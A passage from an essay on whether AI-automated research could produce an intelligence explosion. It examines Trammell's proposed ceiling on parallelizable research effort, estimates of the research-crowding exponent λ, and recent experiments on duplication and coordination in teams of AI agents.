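Trammell proposes that useful research effort is the smaller of the raw effort available and the amount of effort that parallelization technology can absorb. Parallelization technology means the tools and methods that let people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and recombine the results. One example is an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes at once. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

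The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of such a ceiling. It assumes that λ is 0.6 and that today's tools can absorb at most 10,000 times the present research effort.

| Increase in researchers | Speed-up without a ceiling | Speed-up with the ceiling | Constant λ that would give the same speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 16 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 times | 250 | 250 | 0.6 |
| 1 million times | 4,000 | 250 | 0.4 |
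| 100 million times | 63,000 | 250 | 0.3 |

No constant exponent fits the whole column. A λ of 0.6 is correct for increases up to 10,000-fold, but overestimates the speed-up by a factor of 16 at a millionfold increase. A λ of 0.4 is correct at a millionfold increase, but predicts a speed-up of only 40 at 10,000-fold. A real ceiling would probably set in more gradually, but a constant exponent still wouldn't fit.

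Past data may not show where the ceiling is. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, historical estimates of λ describe only what happens below the ceiling.

### How fast the ceiling has to rise

The ceiling can rise as technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast it rises. The percentages in the table come from adding a ceiling to Forethought's equations, with λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. In that model, each doubling of software raises research effort by 41 percent, and effort has to rise by 33 percent to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

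| Trammell's condition for parallelization technology | Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improves at least as fast as research effort | 41 percent or more | The explosion goes ahead as in the standard model |
| Improves more slowly than research effort, but faster than the technological frontier | Between 33 and 41 percent | The explosion is slower |
| Improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | 33 percent | Growth may be faster than before automation, but does not keep accelerating |

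If the ceiling rises by less than 33 percent per doubling, progress slows down once research effort reaches it. The range for a slower explosion is narrow because these inputs give an r of only 1.2. If β were 0.1, r would be 3 and the lower boundary would fall from 33 to 12 percent.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises in AI research. Raising it is also a research problem, so the same limits apply. Trammell concludes that historical growth rates can still rule out an explosion, but can't establish that one will happen.

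### Better researchers and the time they need

The ceiling matters less if progress comes mainly from smarter AI researchers rather than extra copies. Davidson expects smarter researchers to account for a large share of progress, probably most of it, partly because laboratories will already have so many copies that more will add little.

Forethought's model converts gains in ability into extra copies. In Davidson's example, a small gain in ability has the same effect as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The model assumes that every further gain of the same size has the same effect. A genius who makes progress ten times as fast would therefore count as about 500 average researchers, even if no number of average researchers could do the same work.

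Davidson accepts that unlimited gains from literal copies are very unrealistic, but defends the constant exponent because most of the model's "copies" stand for greater ability. This defence works only if increases in ability keep speeding up research at the same rate. Davidson also found that the model may overstate how much ability speeds up research. Its inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) makes research 4 times as fast, but a calculation based partly on a survey of laboratory researchers put the figure at 2.2 times.

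A forecaster should therefore split any predicted increase in research effort into copies, speed and ability, and apply the ceiling only to copies. If a millionfold increase comes from a thousand times as many copies and a thousandfold gain from greater ability, a 10,000-fold ceiling on copies has no effect.

Smarter researchers still have to wait for the next AI system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop. Most takeoff equations treat the loop as continuous, as if each improvement sped up research immediately. In practice, a better training method helps only after a laboratory has trained a model with it.

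Ord proves that progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks toward zero fast enough. If rounds have a minimum length, this can't happen, no matter how much each round achieves. In the earlier example with r = 3 and p = 1, the first doubling of software takes a month and infinitely many doublings fit into 2.7 months. If each doubling requires one round and no round can take less than ten days, software doubles only about five times in that period, a 32-fold improvement.

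The length of a round depends on what is being improved. Designing better chipmaking machines can take decades, improving the main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of the system. He thinks it plausible that progress will accelerate while automation shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, since it would compress a decade of progress into a year.

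Ord also shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens outside that range. Estimates of λ have the same limitation.

### What changes when the researchers are copies

Some causes of lost effort could be worse for AI researchers than for people, since copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the earlier example, a thousand researchers choosing blindly among 1,000 projects covered 632 of them. If a thousand AI copies all chose from the same 100 favourites, they would cover only those 100.

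AI researchers also can't avoid waiting for experiments by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

Other losses should shrink, because copies share knowledge, are easier to coordinate than people, and are unlikely to leave and start a rival company. A laboratory can assign their work centrally and could deliberately make them think differently. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to alter than brains.

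Trammell therefore thinks the ceiling could jump when AI systems take over from people. In the invented example, raising it from 10,000-fold to a millionfold would restore the 4,000-fold speed-up. But even a workforce 100 million times as large would be no more than 4,000 times as fast until the ceiling rose again.

### What teams of AI agents have shown

Experiments have found that AI agents (language models that can write and run code) duplicate one another's work. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, built a system in which an agent called the Advisor gives each of several Workers a different experiment. To test whether this helped, they continued the same saved runs with and without assignments, three times each from two starting points. Without assignments, Workers repeatedly wrote the same feature. They made 10 to 46 percent less progress on speeding up a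 small program, and 52 to 84 percent less on rewriting a software library in assembly language.

The Workers in this test could not see one another's work, which made duplication more likely. But shared notes do not always prevent it. Zhang and colleagues studied a different system, in which agents share their findings, and found two agents writing the same feature from the same starting point. The two then overlapped on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it.

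Sharing findings can even make results worse. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on speeding up programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). It compared agents that worked independently, agents that shared their findings, and agents that shared findings and had specialized roles. Seven combinations of task and model produced valid results.

Sharing alone gave faster programs than independent work in five of the seven cases, but in the other two the programs were 13 and 31 percent slower. Sharing with specialized roles was best in all seven, with running times 1.9 to 27.5 percent shorter than those from independent work. No runs were repeated, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

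Central control does not always help either. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of ten agents that shared a forum with teams of ten in which one agent managed the rest. The managed teams did worse on all three tasks reported, because workers had to wait for the manager and could learn from one another only through it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, by contrast, software summarized the results, and the Advisor used less than 0.6 percent of the tokens (the units of text a model processes).

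These comparisons show that duplication exists and that better organization can reduce it, but they do not measure λ. They vary how a team works while keeping its size fixed, whereas λ describes what happens when the size changes. Their scores are also hard to convert into a pace of research, because a team whose program runs 20 percent faster has not necessarily done its research 20 percent faster.

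A larger budget does not necessarily mean a larger team. In *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), the average score on a set of programming tasks rose from 73.1 to 79.4 percent when the budget increased from 100 work sessions to 500. But at most five agents worked at a time, so the gain came from more total work, not from more agents working in parallel.

### Running the test directly

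Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT faster to train. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

A larger team gets further in the same period and so reaches harder improvements, which means its result reflects β as well as λ. It is better to measure how long each team takes to reach the same target, since all the teams then face the same rise in difficulty. If ten times as many agents reach the target four times as fast, λ is about 0.6 over that range, provided that computing power for experiments grows with the team.

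*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough version of this calculation. It tested teams of agents on 30 machine-learning competitions, with one GPU per agent. The table shows the average percentage of competitors each team beat.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
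| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four agents achieved in 3 hours what one agent achieved in 24, so they were eight times as fast, which implies a λ of 1.5. Going from four agents to eight made almost no difference after 24 hours, which implies a λ near zero. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the last four agents could have produced a real gain, but the results don't support using one exponent across even this small range.

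Estimates of λ that start from one agent mix the benefits of teamwork with the harms of crowding, so a λ above 1 does not show that crowding helps. A single agent can get stuck on a poor approach, and a team is more likely to find a way out. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, extending a single agent's time from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score by only 0.7 points, while adding a second agent for the same 6 hours raised it by 5.4.

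Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of Workers while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. On the program-speeding task, one Worker took 98 hours to use a billion tokens, seven took 18 hours and fifteen took 15 hours, with almost identical final results. Seven Workers were thus 5.4 times as fast as one, which implies an exponent of about 0.9, but going from seven to fifteen implies an exponent of only about 0.3. These figures are rough, because each team may have reached its final result well before using up its tokens.

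The experiment closest to Trammell's proposal, by Wang and colleagues, used up to 100 agents for 12 hours. A single team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where they tested large teams. Dividing the 100 agents into ten separate teams and keeping the best result raised the score by 8 to 30 percent. Copying was part of the problem. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

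This looks like a ceiling that depends on how the agents are organized, as Trammell's theory predicts. But each large team size had only one to five runs, and the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts for the largest teams. The team of 100 might have done better with a better forum.

There is less evidence on training small language models, the kind of problem Trammell suggests. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel and found no gain on a task of this kind, although four agents did better on three other tasks. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and beat the human record, cutting the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, but it doesn't show how progress depends on the number of agents. METR (2026), an organization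 that evaluates AI systems, studies NanoGPT progress as a function of spending, which can pay for more agents, longer work or more experiments.

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind the essay, Trammell suggests another test, which is to check whether each past NanoGPT improvement works without the earlier ones. If most do, a large enough team could have found them all at the same time. If many help only in combination with earlier discoveries, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and extra copies would have saved little time.
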